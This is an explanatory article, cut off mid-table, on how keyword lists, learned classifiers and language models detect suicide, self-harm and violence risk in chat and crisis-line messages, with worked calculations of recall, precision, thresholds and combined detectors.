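# Keyword Rules and Learned Classifiers for Detecting Crisis and Harm in Conversation: Recall, Bias and Auditability

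## What a conversational risk detector does and how it is scored

A conversational risk detector is software that scans messages and flags signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts, self-harm, abuse at home or a plan to hurt someone. Chatbot companies run detectors on their users' messages. Crisis lines and telehealth services run them on messages from people seeking help, and some schools run them on what pupils write on school accounts.

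Services often use risk detectors because messages have to wait in a queue. In 2020 the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline responded to only about 30% of incoming chats and 56% of texts, according to *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention of mental health* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023). Many services answer messages in order of arrival, so a message from someone desperate can wait behind a question about an appointment. With a chatbot, there is usually no human at the other end, and a detector may be the only way anyone else learns of the danger.

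### Where detectors sit and what a flag sets off

In a chatbot, a detector can screen the user's message before the model answers, run alongside the conversation without changing the reply, or check the reply and the stored transcript afterwards. *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes a detector of the second kind, which is separate from the Claude chatbot and displays a banner with helpline details. When people message each other, as in telehealth, the detector usually works in the background and moves worrying messages to the front of a reviewer's list.

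The mildest response to a flag is a banner, but a flag can also change the chatbot's reply. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a chatbot that de-escalates, withholds harmful details or steers towards something safer when it detects signs of risk. In *ChatGPT teen safety*, Constantin (2026) reported in October that ChatGPT will be able to automatically end conversations fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times.

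Other flags bring in human reviewers, and sometimes family, friends or the police. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) says that trained staff review a teenager's flagged conversation and contact the parents if they see acute distress. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), also from OpenAI, says that adults can nominate a friend or relative to receive a similar alert. ChatGPT first tells the user that an alert may go out, reviewers aim to look at the case within an hour, and the contact receives a general reason but no transcript. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that the company refers cases to the police only when there is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Constantin reports more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. An earlier OpenAI post said that the company was not then referring self-harm cases to the police,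 to respect users' privacy.

How good a detector has to be depends on what its flags trigger. A user can dismiss a mistaken banner with one click, but a mistaken alert to a parent can expose something a teenager had told nobody, and a mistaken police visit can be dangerous.

### Rules, learned classifiers and mixtures

A rule-based detector flags a message when it meets written conditions. The most common form is a lexicon, a list of words and phrases such as "kill myself" or "hopelessness", often sorted into categories. Text patterns can extend an entry to cover variant spellings or word order. Anyone who has the list can work out by hand whether a given message will be flagged. But the list contains only what people thought to include, and a bare phrase match flags "this homework makes me want to kill myself" just as it would a sincere statement of suicidal intent.

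A learned classifier decides using parameters fitted to data. It may be a small statistical formula that adds up weights for words and turns the sum into a probability, or a large language model instructed to sort messages into "crisis" and "not crisis". *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset for Identifying Mental Health* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tested a language-model detector built by the health technology company Verily. A learned classifier can catch wording that nobody listed, but its decisions are harder to inspect because they depend on numerical parameters, and a large model has billions of these.

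Many products combine keyword rules with learned classifiers. In the telehealth system that Swaminathan and colleagues built, a phrase filter runs first and a learned classifier scores only the messages it lets through. In this arrangement, called a cascade, the classifier cannot recover a message that the filter drops. OpenAI lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching (comparing content with digital fingerprints of known material) among the tools it uses to monitor for violence.

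### What counts as a true case

Scoring a detector requires a definition of what it should find. Studies in this field use the word "suicide" for three different targets. The broadest is any mention of the subject, including a student's essay question or a novelist's plot. A narrower target is present suicidal thoughts, meaning that the writer is currently thinking about dying. The narrowest is imminent danger, meaning that a person is likely to act within hours or days. A detector built for mentions will look far too prone to false alarms if a study scores it on imminent danger, and one built for imminent danger will seem to miss most people who have suicidal thoughts.

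Anthropic's documents show how different detecting mentions of suicide can be from assessing risk. In a post on user wellbeing, the company says that its classifier flags possible suicidal thoughts and also fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm. Its written protocol adds people who ask how to help someone else. This is close to detecting mentions, which makes sense for triggering a banner. According to the same protocol, staff use a separate procedure to weigh how specific and how imminent a risk is when concerns reach the company by other routes, such as user reports.

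OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. These figures are easy to confuse, but the first is a share of users rather than messages, and only the second includes implicit indicators.

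"Crisis" can also cover much more than suicide. Swaminathan and colleagues counted any message that deserved a specialist's attention for suicidal or homicidal thoughts, domestic violence or self-injury without suicidal intent. When in doubt, they labelled a message as a crisis, so "I'm so depressed" counted as one. Nelson and colleagues included psychosis, eating disorders and substance misuse. Recall figures from studies with such different definitions do not measure the same thing.

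Counsellors or clinicians assign some labels, and researchers infer others from where a post appeared. They treat posts in a forum for suicidal people as suicidal and posts from elsewhere as harmless. This produces huge datasets with little effort, but it mislabels a worried brother's request for advice as suicidal and a suicidal post in a gaming forum as harmless. A classifier can also score well on such data just by learning the language typical of the forum.

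Human readers do better, though not perfectly. In the telehealth study, labellers trained by crisis specialists agreed on 92.8% of a sample of 300 messages. In the study by Nelson and colleagues, two clinicians agreed almost completely on 1,800 messages, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.99 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). But language models had written those messages, and 91% of the crisis messages stated the risk outright. Clinicians on the same project also reviewed 794 messages from an existing NVIDIA dataset and changed 6.9% of the labels, with nearly equal numbers in each direction. A detector that matched the old labels perfectly would have been about 93% accurate under the new ones, so small differences between the highest-scoring detectors may reflect whose labels the study used.

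These labels are also judgements about text and rarely record what the writer went on to do. Nelson and colleagues cite research in which clinicians detected crises only slightly better than chance. High recall against clinicians' labels therefore shows only that a detector catches most of the cases clinicians flagged.

### One example, scored

Suppose a service receives 100,000 messages in a month and 500 of them are true crises. The base rate, the share of true risk cases among all messages scanned, is 0.5%. Swaminathan and colleagues found nearly the same rate, 0.55%, in a month of patients' messages.

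Two hypothetical detectors each flag 450 of the 500 crises. Both have a recall (called sensitivity in medical papers) of 90%, which is the share of true cases flagged. The first detector also wrongly flags 9% of the 99,500 harmless messages, and the second wrongly flags 2%. Their specificity, the share of harmless messages not flagged, is therefore 91% and 98%. Precision, called positive predictive value in medical papers, is the share of flags that are correct.

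| | 9% false flags | 2% false flags |
|---|---|---|
| Crises flagged | 450 | 450 |
| Crises missed | 50 | 50 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 8,955 | 1,990 |
| All flags | 9,405 | 2,440 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 91% | 98% |
| Precision | 4.8% | 18% |

Even with a specificity of 91%, 19 of every 20 flags are wrong. Harmless messages outnumber crises by 199 to 1, so wrongly flagging a small share of them produces far more false flags than correct ones. Better recall would hardly help, since catching all 500 crises would raise the first detector's precision only to 5.3%. For half the flags to be correct at 90% recall, the share of harmless messages flagged would have to fall to about 0.45%.

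Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is misleading here. A program that never flags anything is 99.5% accurate on this traffic. The detector with 9% false flags is only 91% accurate, even though it finds 450 people the other program misses.

Precision also changes with the base rate, even when the detector stays the same. On a test set split evenly between crises and harmless messages, the 9% detector would have a precision of 91%. At 0.05%, the rate OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT messages, its precision would be 0.5%, or one correct flag in 200. Many published tests use balanced sets because finding 500 cases at a base rate of 0.5% would mean labeling 100,000 messages. Nelson and colleagues tested their filter on a balanced set, where it had a recall of 99.0% and a specificity of 99.2%, and projected a precision of 72% at a base rate of 2%. At the 0.5% of the invented example,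 the same recall and specificity give a precision under 40%. Nelson and colleagues concluded that a substantial number of false alarms is inevitable when cases are rare, and that a person has to check the flags.

### Setting a threshold

Most learned classifiers produce a score, and the detector raises a flag when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more crises but also flags more harmless messages. A plain phrase list has no threshold, so its owner makes the same trade-off by adding or deleting phrases.

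Researchers often summarise a classifier's performance across all thresholds with the AUC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the rate of false flags. It equals the chance that a random risk case scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC does not depend on how rare risk cases are, so it is useful for comparing classifiers but a poor guide to reviewers' workload. The 9% detector has an AUC of 0.905 if its yes-or-no output is treated as the score and ties count as half, but its reviewers would still open about 20 false alarms for every real crisis they found.

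Choosing the threshold is a decision about costs. Let C_fp be the cost of a false alarm, C_fn the cost of a miss, and p the probability that a message is a crisis. Flagging the message carries an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fp, since the flag does harm only if the message is harmless. Staying silent carries an expected cost of p × C_fn. Flagging is the cheaper choice when the second cost exceeds the first, which rearranges to:

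p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

The telehealth company's staff decided that a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, which gives a threshold of 1/21, or about 0.048. If the two were equally bad, the threshold would be 0.5. A company that thinks a needless banner does almost no harm can set the threshold very low. Anthropic says on its help page that it would rather offer unneeded support than miss somebody, and OpenAI similarly accepts some false alarms in its alerts to parents as better than silence. A service can also use different thresholds for different actions, such as showing a banner at a score of 0.01 and alerting a human reviewer at 0.05.

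Under the 20-to-1 ratio, each false alarm adds one penalty point and each miss adds 20. With no detector, 500 missed crises add up to 10,000 points. Of the two invented detectors, the one with 9% false flags totals 9,955 points, 8,955 from false alarms and 1,000 from misses, so it is barely worth switching on. The one with 2% false flags totals 2,990. The two have equal recall, so the whole difference comes from false alarms. A service that treats false alarms as only a nuisance can end up with a detector that does almost no net good by the service's own weighting.

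The formula works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 5% of messages scored at 0.05, for example, are crises. Developers often add extra crisis messages to their training data because a random sample contains so few. Swaminathan and colleagues point out that a classifier trained this way is likely to overestimate the probability of a crisis in ordinary traffic, which puts more harmless messages above the threshold.

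### From single messages to conversations

Everything so far treats messages one at a time, but people write many. If a detector wrongly flags a share f of harmless messages, and its errors are independent of one another, the chance of at least one false flag in a harmless conversation of n messages is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

With f at 2%, a conversation of 50 messages has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. With f at 9%, the chance is 85% after only 20 messages. Even with f at 0.1%, it is about 5% over 50 messages, which affects many people across millions of conversations. Once Anthropic's banner has appeared, it is not shown again for about two hours, which limits repeated false alarms but doesn't prevent the first.

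In practice, a detector's errors cluster within conversations. Somebody writing a crime novel will set off the detector repeatedly, while somebody planning a holiday may never do so. For a given average error rate, fewer conversations therefore contain a false alarm than the formula for independent errors predicts, but those that do contain more of them. Misses cluster too. When a person states a crisis three times, a detector with 60% recall has a 94% chance of catching at least one statement if its errors are independent. The chance is much lower if all three statements use a slang term the detector does not cover.

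Some danger is apparent only when several messages are read together. OpenAI gives the example of a request that looks ordinary until it is read alongside earlier signs of distress, perhaps from another conversation. To keep that context, the company has a model write short notes on earlier safety-relevant exchanges and stores them for a limited time. Nelson and colleagues tested only single messages and warn that performance may drop in longer exchanges. The same detector can have very different recall per message, per conversation and per person, so researchers have to state which one they are reporting.

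### Following and checking a decision

None of these scores measures whether anyone can understand or check a detector. Interpretability is how well a person can follow the actual steps from a message to a decision. Auditability is how well an outsider can establish what a detector does, why it flagged or missed a case, and whether it has changed. A phrase list that a company keeps secret can therefore be fully interpretable to its staff but barely auditable by anyone else. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a decision that a separate method produces afterwards, for instance by highlighting the words that seem to have mattered. It may not match the detector's actual computation.

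## How phrase lists and learned classifiers reach a decision

Detectors differ in how much they rely on rules people write in advance and how much on patterns software learns from examples. The designs below are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to follow.

### Exact phrases

The simplest detector is a list of exact phrases. People choose every entry, the detector needs no training, and the matching phrase is the complete reason for the flag. But the detector finds only the exact wording. In *Text Psychometrics*, Low, Mair and colleagues give the example of a list that contains "suicide attempt" and therefore misses "attempted suicide".

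The entries in a phrase list can come from data, though the finished list is still a plain rule. To build a list for finding tweets, Burnap, Colombo and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-class machine classification of suicide-related communication on Twitter*, asked crowd workers whether the writers of 1,800 posts from other websites seemed suicidal. Software ranked phrases by how well they distinguished the posts judged suicidal, and two suicide researchers cut the top 500 down to 62, including "kill myself", "don't want to exist" and "asleep and never wake".

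The list also collected many tweets that did not express suicidal thoughts. In a labelled sample of 816 tweets, 13% showed possible suicidal intent, 30% were flippant and 15% reported a suicide. About a fifth of the sample came from a separate search for the names of people who had died, so the list's own precision was probably a little higher than 13%, but not much above 17%.

### Text patterns and base forms

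Developers can make one entry cover several wordings through lemmatisation, which reduces words to a base form. "Ran" and "runs" both become "run", and the entry "kill myself" also matches "killing myself". Swaminathan and colleagues lemmatised the 275 entries in their telehealth filter.

A regular expression is a line of symbols that describes a pattern of characters, including what must not appear nearby. An example in *Text mining for disease surveillance in veterinary clinical data* finds "lame" or "limp" in animals' records, but skips "blame", "inflamed" and "not lame". For psychiatric notes, the rules in *Identifying Suicide Ideation and Suicidal Attempts in a Psychiatric Clinical Research Database* match any sentence that contains a word beginning "suicid" and a word beginning "ideat", in either order. A negating phrase from either of two lists cancels the match.

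Phrase lists need extra rules for negation because a bare match treats "suicidal" and "not suicidal" alike. *Negation detection in Swedish clinical text* describes NegEx, a widely used tool that relies on three lists: phrases that negate what follows, such as "no signs of"; phrases that negate what came before, such as "unlikely"; and phrases that look like negations but aren't. *A Novel Technique to Identify Intimate Partner Violence in a Hospital Setting* uses a simplified version that marks every word between "denies" and the next full stop as negated, so "Patient denies drug, alcohol use and intimate partner violence" raises no flag.

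These rules fail when the format changes. In the hospital records behind *Screening pregnant women for suicidal behavior in electronic medical records*, clinicians often wrote "suicidal behavior: denied", and NegEx did not recognise a negation that came after a colon. Reviewers confirmed suicidal behavior in only 30% of the women the system flagged, and mishandled negation was a major cause of the errors. The rules in *Developing a Natural Language Processing tool to identify perinatal self-harm* instead use the grammatical links between words to check whether a mention of harm is tied to a negative, as in "she did not cut herself" or "she denies any self-harm".

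All of these examples come from clinical records, where professionals repeat stock phrases. People writing about themselves are less predictable. A rule that ignores everything after "can't" would miss "I can't stop thinking about suicide", and the same rule for "don't" would miss "I don't want to exist". Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call hand-written rules fragile because features of language interact and situations change. Each new exception fixes one error but can introduce another, and it gives anyone reading the rules one more condition to follow.

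### Categories and counts

A lexicon sorted into categories can count matches in each category as well as give a yes or no. In an example from Low and colleagues, the writer of a short message feels "all alone", finds therapy useless and believes that nobody cares. A lexicon might count "alone" under loneliness and "therapy" under treatment. Some lexicons have much finer categories, such as the Suicide Risk Lexicon, which has 49.

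A clinician could write a rule for turning the counts into a decision, for instance that one match under suicide planning raises a flag but it takes two under hopelessness. Or software can learn a weight for each category from labelled conversations. Low and colleagues recommend learned weights because they expect raw counts to perform poorly. A detector built this way has a hand-written vocabulary and a learned scoring rule, so it is part phrase list and part learned classifier.

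Counts don't show whose trouble a message describes. The hospital system in *Predictive structured–unstructured interactions in EHR models* addresses this by tagging some mentions as family history, which again requires rules written for that purpose.

### Weighted words

A weighted word model drops the hand-written vocabulary. Software takes the words in the training messages, turns each message into numbers and learns how much each word should count. The usual numbers are tf-idf scores, short for "term frequency times inverse document frequency". In the version that the software library scikit-learn uses, described in scikit-learn's *Feature extraction*, the score of a term t in a message d is:

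tf-idf(t, d) = tf(t, d) × [ln((1 + n) / (1 + df(t))) + 1]

Here tf(t, d) is the number of times the term occurs in the message, n is the number of messages in the collection, and df(t) is the number of messages that contain the term. Rare terms therefore count for more. In an invented collection of 1,000 messages, one use of a word found in 199 of them scores 2.6, while one use of "suicidal", found in four, scores 6.3. The library then rescales each message's scores so that their squares add up to 1, which keeps long messages from getting larger scores just because of their length.

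Logistic regression turns these scores into a probability. As Jurafsky and Martin set it out, the model multiplies each score x by a weight w, adds the results to a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A positive weight pushes the message towards "crisis" and a negative weight pushes it away. People label the messages, and training then adjusts the weights and the constant until the probabilities fit those labels as well as possible.

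A classifier that uses only single words as terms ignores word order. Developers can recover some of that information by adding phrases, so that "not suicidal" becomes a term with its own weight. Swaminathan and colleagues used phrases of up to five words. They shortened the list with a form of training that sets the weights of unhelpful terms to zero, then checked that the remaining terms made clinical sense. Longer phrases capture more context, but each appears less often, so there are fewer examples from which to learn its weight. Swaminathan and colleagues had only 1,202 labelled messages, and few five-word phrases recur in a collection that small.

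Misspellings cause a similar problem, because a misspelt word counts as a different term. Some models therefore use short runs of letters instead of whole words. In scikit-learn's example, "words" and the typing error "wprds" share four of eight two-letter features, so the model can treat them as related. However, a weight on a pair of letters is much harder for a reader to interpret than a weight on a word.

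### Similarity to listed phrases

A detector can also ask how close a message comes to a listed phrase in meaning. A separate model converts each piece of text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings tend to have similar numbers. The usual measure of closeness between embeddings a and b is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The formula multiplies matching entries in the two lists, adds the products, and divides the sum by both lists' vector lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

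Low and colleagues split a message into clauses, use an embedding model to compare each clause with every listed phrase, and keep the highest similarity score. In their loneliness example, that score is 0.77, for the clause "I've been feeling all alone". People write the phrases and set a threshold, but they don't need labelled crisis messages. The embedding model's developers have already trained it on general text. A reader can see which clause was close to which phrase, but not why the model rated them as similar.

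Embeddings often handle negation poorly. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) compares the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its own negated version. Most of the embedding models did not score the paraphrase much higher than the negation, as they should have. "I am not suicidal" is therefore likely to have an embedding very close to that of a listed "I am suicidal". A similarity detector can catch synonyms that a phrase list misses, but still flag denials as the list does.

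### Fine-tuned transformers

A transformer is a neural network that represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers and revises those numbers through a series of layers. In each layer, a word's new numbers come partly from a weighted mixture of the numbers for the words around it, and the network computes the weights from the words themselves. By the last layer, "suicidal" therefore has different numbers in "I am suicidal", "I am not suicidal" and "my brother is suicidal".

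Developers usually start with a network that has already learned general language patterns, typically by predicting hidden words in a large amount of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller labelled set. Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues (2023), in *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk*, did this for SafeUT, a crisis chat service in the western United States. They began with RoBERTa, a general transformer, and continued its language training on 120,000 SafeUT conversations containing almost 2.5 million messages. They then trained it to separate lower from higher risk, using 80% of the 5,992 conversations that counsellors had labelled.

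The last step in Broadbent and colleagues' model is a weighted sum, much as in logistic regression, but its inputs are the numbers in an averaged embedding rather than individual words. A reader can interpret a weight on the word "overdose" but not a weight on the 212th number in an embedding. Broadbent and colleagues could plot the risk score after each message, which shows where in a conversation the score rose but not why. They also trained the model from five random starting points and got slightly different results each time, so retraining on identical data can change individual decisions.

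### Language models given a policy

A large language model can classify messages without training on a service's own labelled data. Developers give it a written policy and the message, and ask for a decision. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two downloadable models for this purpose. According to the post, an ordinary classifier learns from labelled examples and never sees the policy that the labellers followed. If a service decides to include people who are worried about a friend, it has to relabel messages and retrain an ordinary classifier, whereas with a policy-reading model it can edit a paragraph of the policy.

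Writing that paragraph well is difficult. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), which introduces ready-made policies on subjects such as dangerous challenges, says that even experienced teams struggle to turn broad goals into precise rules. For example, the instruction "Flag messages about self-harm" doesn't specify whether to flag song lyrics, mentions of old scars or a question from a worried parent.

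The model also has to apply the policy correctly. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard describes an internal test in which each model received several policies at once and had to label the text correctly under all of them. The larger model did so for 46.3% of the texts, against 32.5% for the general model it came from. These figures are lower than accuracy on a single policy would be, because one wrong label made the whole text count as a failure. Still, OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples could outperform the policy-reading models.

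Many of these models write out their reasoning before they decide. *LPG* (2026) reports that detectors with explicit reasoning ran more than ten times slower than the alternatives. The reasoning is useful to a reviewer, but it is generated text and may not match the computation behind the decision. OpenAI warns that it can include invented material, such as rules that are not in the supplied policy. *RealGuard* (2026) describes a faster design that reasons in numbers instead of words and has a separate component that writes a post-hoc explanation on request.

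### Hand-written and readable are different properties

The term "rule-based" describes where a system's conditions came from, which is separate from whether the system is interpretable, meaning that a person can follow those conditions.

| Design | What people write | What training fits | What a reader can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact phrases | Every phrase | Nothing | The phrase that matched |
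| Text patterns | Patterns and exceptions | Nothing | The pattern that matched and any exception that cancelled it |
| Categories and counts | Phrases, categories and sometimes the scoring rule | Sometimes a weight for each category | Which categories matched, and how often |
| Weighted words | Labels for the training messages | A weight for each word or phrase | Each word's exact contribution |
| Similarity to phrases | Reference phrases and a threshold | The embedding model, on general text | The closest phrase and its score |
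| Fine-tuned transformer | Labels for the training messages | Millions of parameters | The score, and how it changes when the text changes |
| Language model with a policy | The policy | Billions of parameters | The policy, the decision and any written reasoning |

A weighted word model learns its weights from data, but anyone who has them can recompute a decision with a calculator. Low and colleagues define explainability as how easily a person can simulate the steps from input to output, and they count linear models among the easy cases. People wrote the policy in the last row and anyone can read it, but nobody can work through the billions of parameters in the model that applies it to a message.

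Size also affects how easy a method is to understand. The hospital lexicon in *Predictive structured–unstructured interactions in EHR models* has 1,273 words and phrases under 480 concepts, with additional tags for negation and family history. Tracing one match is easy, but it is hard to read the whole lexicon and predict what it will miss. A weighted word model with 40 terms could be much easier to understand, although learned weights can mislead. If "kill" and "myself" nearly always appear together in the training data, training can split the weight between them in many ways, so a small weight on "myself" would not show that the word is unimportant.

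### Five messages through three detectors

Suppose a service wants to flag people who are currently having suicidal thoughts, and it receives five messages. The outputs below are invented for illustration. The phrase list flags exact matches of "kill myself", "suicidal" or "want to die". The classifiers flag any message with a probability above 0.048, the threshold for the 20-to-1 cost ratio used earlier.

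| Message | Phrase list | Weighted words | Context-reading classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I want to kill myself" | Flag | Flag (0.38) | Flag (0.98) |
| "I'm tired of being alive" | No flag | Flag (0.08) | Flag (0.90) |
| "This exam is killing me" | No flag | No flag (0.02) | No flag (0.01) |
| "I'm not suicidal" | Flag | Flag (0.21) | No flag (0.02) |
| "My brother is suicidal" | Flag | Flag (0.18) | No flag (0.03) |

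The weighted word model reduces words to their base form and, for simplicity, counts each word present as 1. Its constant is −5. The weights are 4 for "suicidal", 2.5 for "kill", 2 for "myself", 1.5 for "alive", 1 for "tired", −0.3 for "not", −0.5 for "brother" and −1.5 for "exam". All other words have a weight of zero. The explicit statement gets −5 + 2.5 + 2 = −0.5, which the logistic formula converts to 0.38.

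Only the explicit and indirect statements are true cases under this service's definition. The phrase list misses the indirect one because nobody thought to include it. Swaminathan and colleagues found "tired of being alive" in a crisis message that their much longer list had missed, and they reviewed such misses to find phrases to add. The weighted word model catches the message through "tired" and "alive". It would give the same score to "so glad to be alive, just tired after the gym", because it adds up word weights without accounting for how the words relate.

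The list classifies the exam message correctly only by luck. If its owner widened "kill myself" to cover any form of "kill" followed by "me" or "myself", the list would flag the message. The weighted word model classifies it correctly because training on many harmless complaints about exams gave "exam" a negative weight. That weight also makes the model less likely to flag a student in real trouble. "I failed my exam and I'm tired of being alive" scores −4, or 0.02, and raises no flag.

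Both simpler detectors get the denial wrong. The word "not" has little weight because it appears both in harmless messages and in "I do not want to live". If the training data contained enough denials, the pair "not suicidal" might get a weight of −4, which would lower the probability to 0.005. But "not feeling suicidal" doesn't contain that pair, so its score would stay at 0.21. A context-reading classifier can handle both wordings, but it uses only the text, and someone who denies suicidal thoughts may be hiding them.

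Whether the message about the brother should be flagged depends on the service. Anthropic's protocol, for example, counts people who ask how to help someone else, and under a rule like that the context-reading classifier would miss this message. To flag such messages, a policy-reading model needs one more sentence in its policy, while a fine-tuned transformer needs new labels. The phrase list already flags the message, but it would send the sibling who wrote it the same response it sends to someone who is suicidal.

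### Obvious phrases that a classifier can miss

The context-reading column shows a perfect score because the sentences are easy. A learned classifier can still fail on wording that any person would recognise, because it is trained to get most examples right and a rare phrase barely affects its overall score. Low and colleagues point out that a classifier for eating problems can score well while missing "anorexia" if the word rarely appears in the test data.

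They tested for this by giving each model lists of words and phrases clinicians rated as highly typical of an issue, and counting how many it recognised. Gemma 7B, a prompted language model, recognised 91% on average across the issues, but only 50% on its worst issue. GPT-4o, a larger model tested with phrases for a set of Reddit topics, averaged 94%, with a low of 85%. The phrases came without surrounding sentences, which puts models that read context at some disadvantage. These models are far from the newest, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. The test is still worth running on any new model, because a high average can hide a topic on which the detector misses half the phrases.

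When Low and colleagues ran their similarity method on crisis conversations, its average AUC was 0.82 whether it used one reference phrase per issue or many. But the single-phrase version recognised 51% of the typical phrases, while the many-phrase version recognised all of them. The perfect result is partly circular, since the test phrases and the reference phrases came from the same lexicon, but the gap still shows that two detectors with equal AUCs can differ greatly in which phrases they miss.

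If "anorexia" is on a phrase list, the list will catch the word every time it appears correctly spelt. *Using large language models to create lexicons for interpretable text models*, which introduced the Suicide Risk Lexicon, therefore suggests running a lexicon alongside a language model to guarantee that particular keywords are caught.

Repeatability gives phrase lists little advantage over many learned classifiers, because a logistic regression or a fine-tuned transformer with fixed parameters also gives essentially the same answer each time. Models that generate text, however, are hard to make fully repeatable, as Low and colleagues note. In their study, about 3% of the language models' outputs also did not follow the requested format, and the researchers substituted random scores.

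### Combining a list with a classifier

Lists and classifiers fail in different ways, so it seems natural to use both. The invented service from earlier has 500 crises among 100,000 messages. Its phrase list and classifier each have 90% recall, but the list wrongly flags 9% of harmless messages and the classifier wrongly flags 2%. For now, we assume that their errors are independent.

In a cascade, both detectors must flag a message. Recall is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and the share of harmless messages flagged is 0.09 × 0.02, or 0.18%. If a flag from either detector is enough, the service misses only the crises that both miss, so recall rises to 1 − 0.1 × 0.1, or 99%. But the share of harmless messages flagged also rises, to 1 − 0.91 × 0.98, or 10.8%.

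| Arrangement | Crises flagged | False alarms | All flags | Precision | Penalty points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List alone | 450 | 8,955 | 9,405 | 4.8% | 9,955 |
| Classifier alone | 450 | 1,990 | 2,440 | 18% | 2,990 |
| Cascade | 405 | 179 | 584 | 69% | 2,079 |
| Either may flag | 495 | 10,766 | 11,261 | 4.4% | 10,866 |

The last column again counts 20 penalty points for each miss and one for each false alarm. The cascade has the lowest total, even though it misses 95 people instead of 50. Letting either detector flag gives a higher total than having no detector, which would score 10,000 points. The ranking depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is worse than about 40 false alarms, the classifier alone beats the cascade, and if it is worse than about 195, letting either detector flag is best. For a service that only shows a banner, a miss could easily be worse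 than 195 false alarms.

Whether a list is a good choice also depends on its position. As the first stage of a cascade, it needs to be broad. If this list caught 99% of crises instead of 90%, the cascade's recall would rise from 81% to 89%. As a backstop beside a classifier, a list should be short and specific. One that caught only 40% of crises but wrongly flagged just 0.1% of harmless messages would raise recall from the classifier's 90% to 94% and add fewer than 100 false alarms. The penalty would fall from 2,990 to about 2,690.

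Cascades save computing as well as reviewers' time. In the example, the classifier processes only the 9,405 messages that the list flags, which matters when the classifier is a slow language model. Both stages can also be learned models. For self-harm, OpenAI first runs a small, fast classifier with high recall, then has a reasoning model review what it flags.

Some systems run a classifier first and a phrase list second. *Medication-related suicide plans in children and adolescents* examines planned overdoses among young people who contacted Crisis Text Line, a US texting service. Its classifier was trained to find the point where a volunteer asked about a planned method. Software then searched the texter's reply for listed drug names, allowing for some misspelling. A classifier suits the first step because volunteers can phrase the question in countless ways, and a list suits the second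 because the drug names come from an official directory. When the classifier found no such question, software guarded against a miss by searching all of the texter's messages for overdose keywords and looking for drug names there.

### When both detectors make the same mistakes

In practice, the two detectors' errors are rarely independent. Both may flag a crime novelist's draft and miss a person in crisis who writes only "thanks for everything, take care of the dog". The next table varies how many of the classifier's errors the phrase list also makes, while holding each detector's recall and false-alarm rate fixed.

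| Classifier's errors that the list shares | Cascade recall | Cascade precision | Either-may-flag recall | Either-may-flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As many as chance predicts | 81% | 69% | 99% | 4.4% |
| Half | 85% | 30% | 95% | 4.6% |
| All | 90% | 18% | 90% | 4.8% |

Shared misses raise the cascade's recall, because the list then drops fewer crises that the classifier would have caught, but shared false alarms lower its precision, because the classifier no longer removes them. When a flag from either detector is enough, the extra recall shrinks as the misses overlap. With complete overlap, the cascade performs the same as the classifier alone, and the either-detector arrangement performs the same as the list alone.

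The way developers collect training data can create this overlap. Swaminathan and colleagues trained their classifier only on messages that had passed the phrase filter, because labelling a random sample would have been slow. The training data therefore contained no examples of crises worded entirely outside the list. Running the classifier on all messages might catch fewer of the crises the list misses than its measured recall suggests.

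Using several language models may not help much either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of multiple-choice questions correctly, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often agreed on the same wrong option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their wrong answers. Both papers used tasks far from crisis detection. In a yes-or-no task, two wrong detectors always give the same wrong answer, so the important measure is how often both are wrong on the same message. Measuring this requires running both on the same labelled messages and counting the errors they share.

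## Comparisons on the same labelled conversations

Running several detectors on the same labelled conversations removes the differences in definitions and messages that make recall figures from separate papers hard to compare. But the detectors may still flag at different thresholds, and one may have been trained on thousands of examples and another on none. Labelling mistakes also affect every detector's score.

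Few of these comparisons include a plain phrase list with a written rule. The readable detectors are usually word-count models or lexicons with a learned weight for each category, so the results apply more to simple, readable models than to hand-written rules.

### Word counts and a transformer on crisis chats

In 2023, researchers fine-tuned a transformer for the SafeUT crisis chat service and built a much simpler baseline, a logistic regression on tf-idf scores for single words and pairs of words. Both models used the same 5,992 chats, which SafeUT's counsellors had rated for risk. The researchers merged the moderate, high and emergency ratings into a "higher risk" group, which made up 14.7% of the chats. They kept about 600 chats for the final test, of which roughly 88 were higher risk.

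| | Transformer | Word counts |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.904 | 0.882 |
| Recall | 62% | 40% |
| Lower-risk chats wrongly flagged | 7.1% | Slightly fewer |

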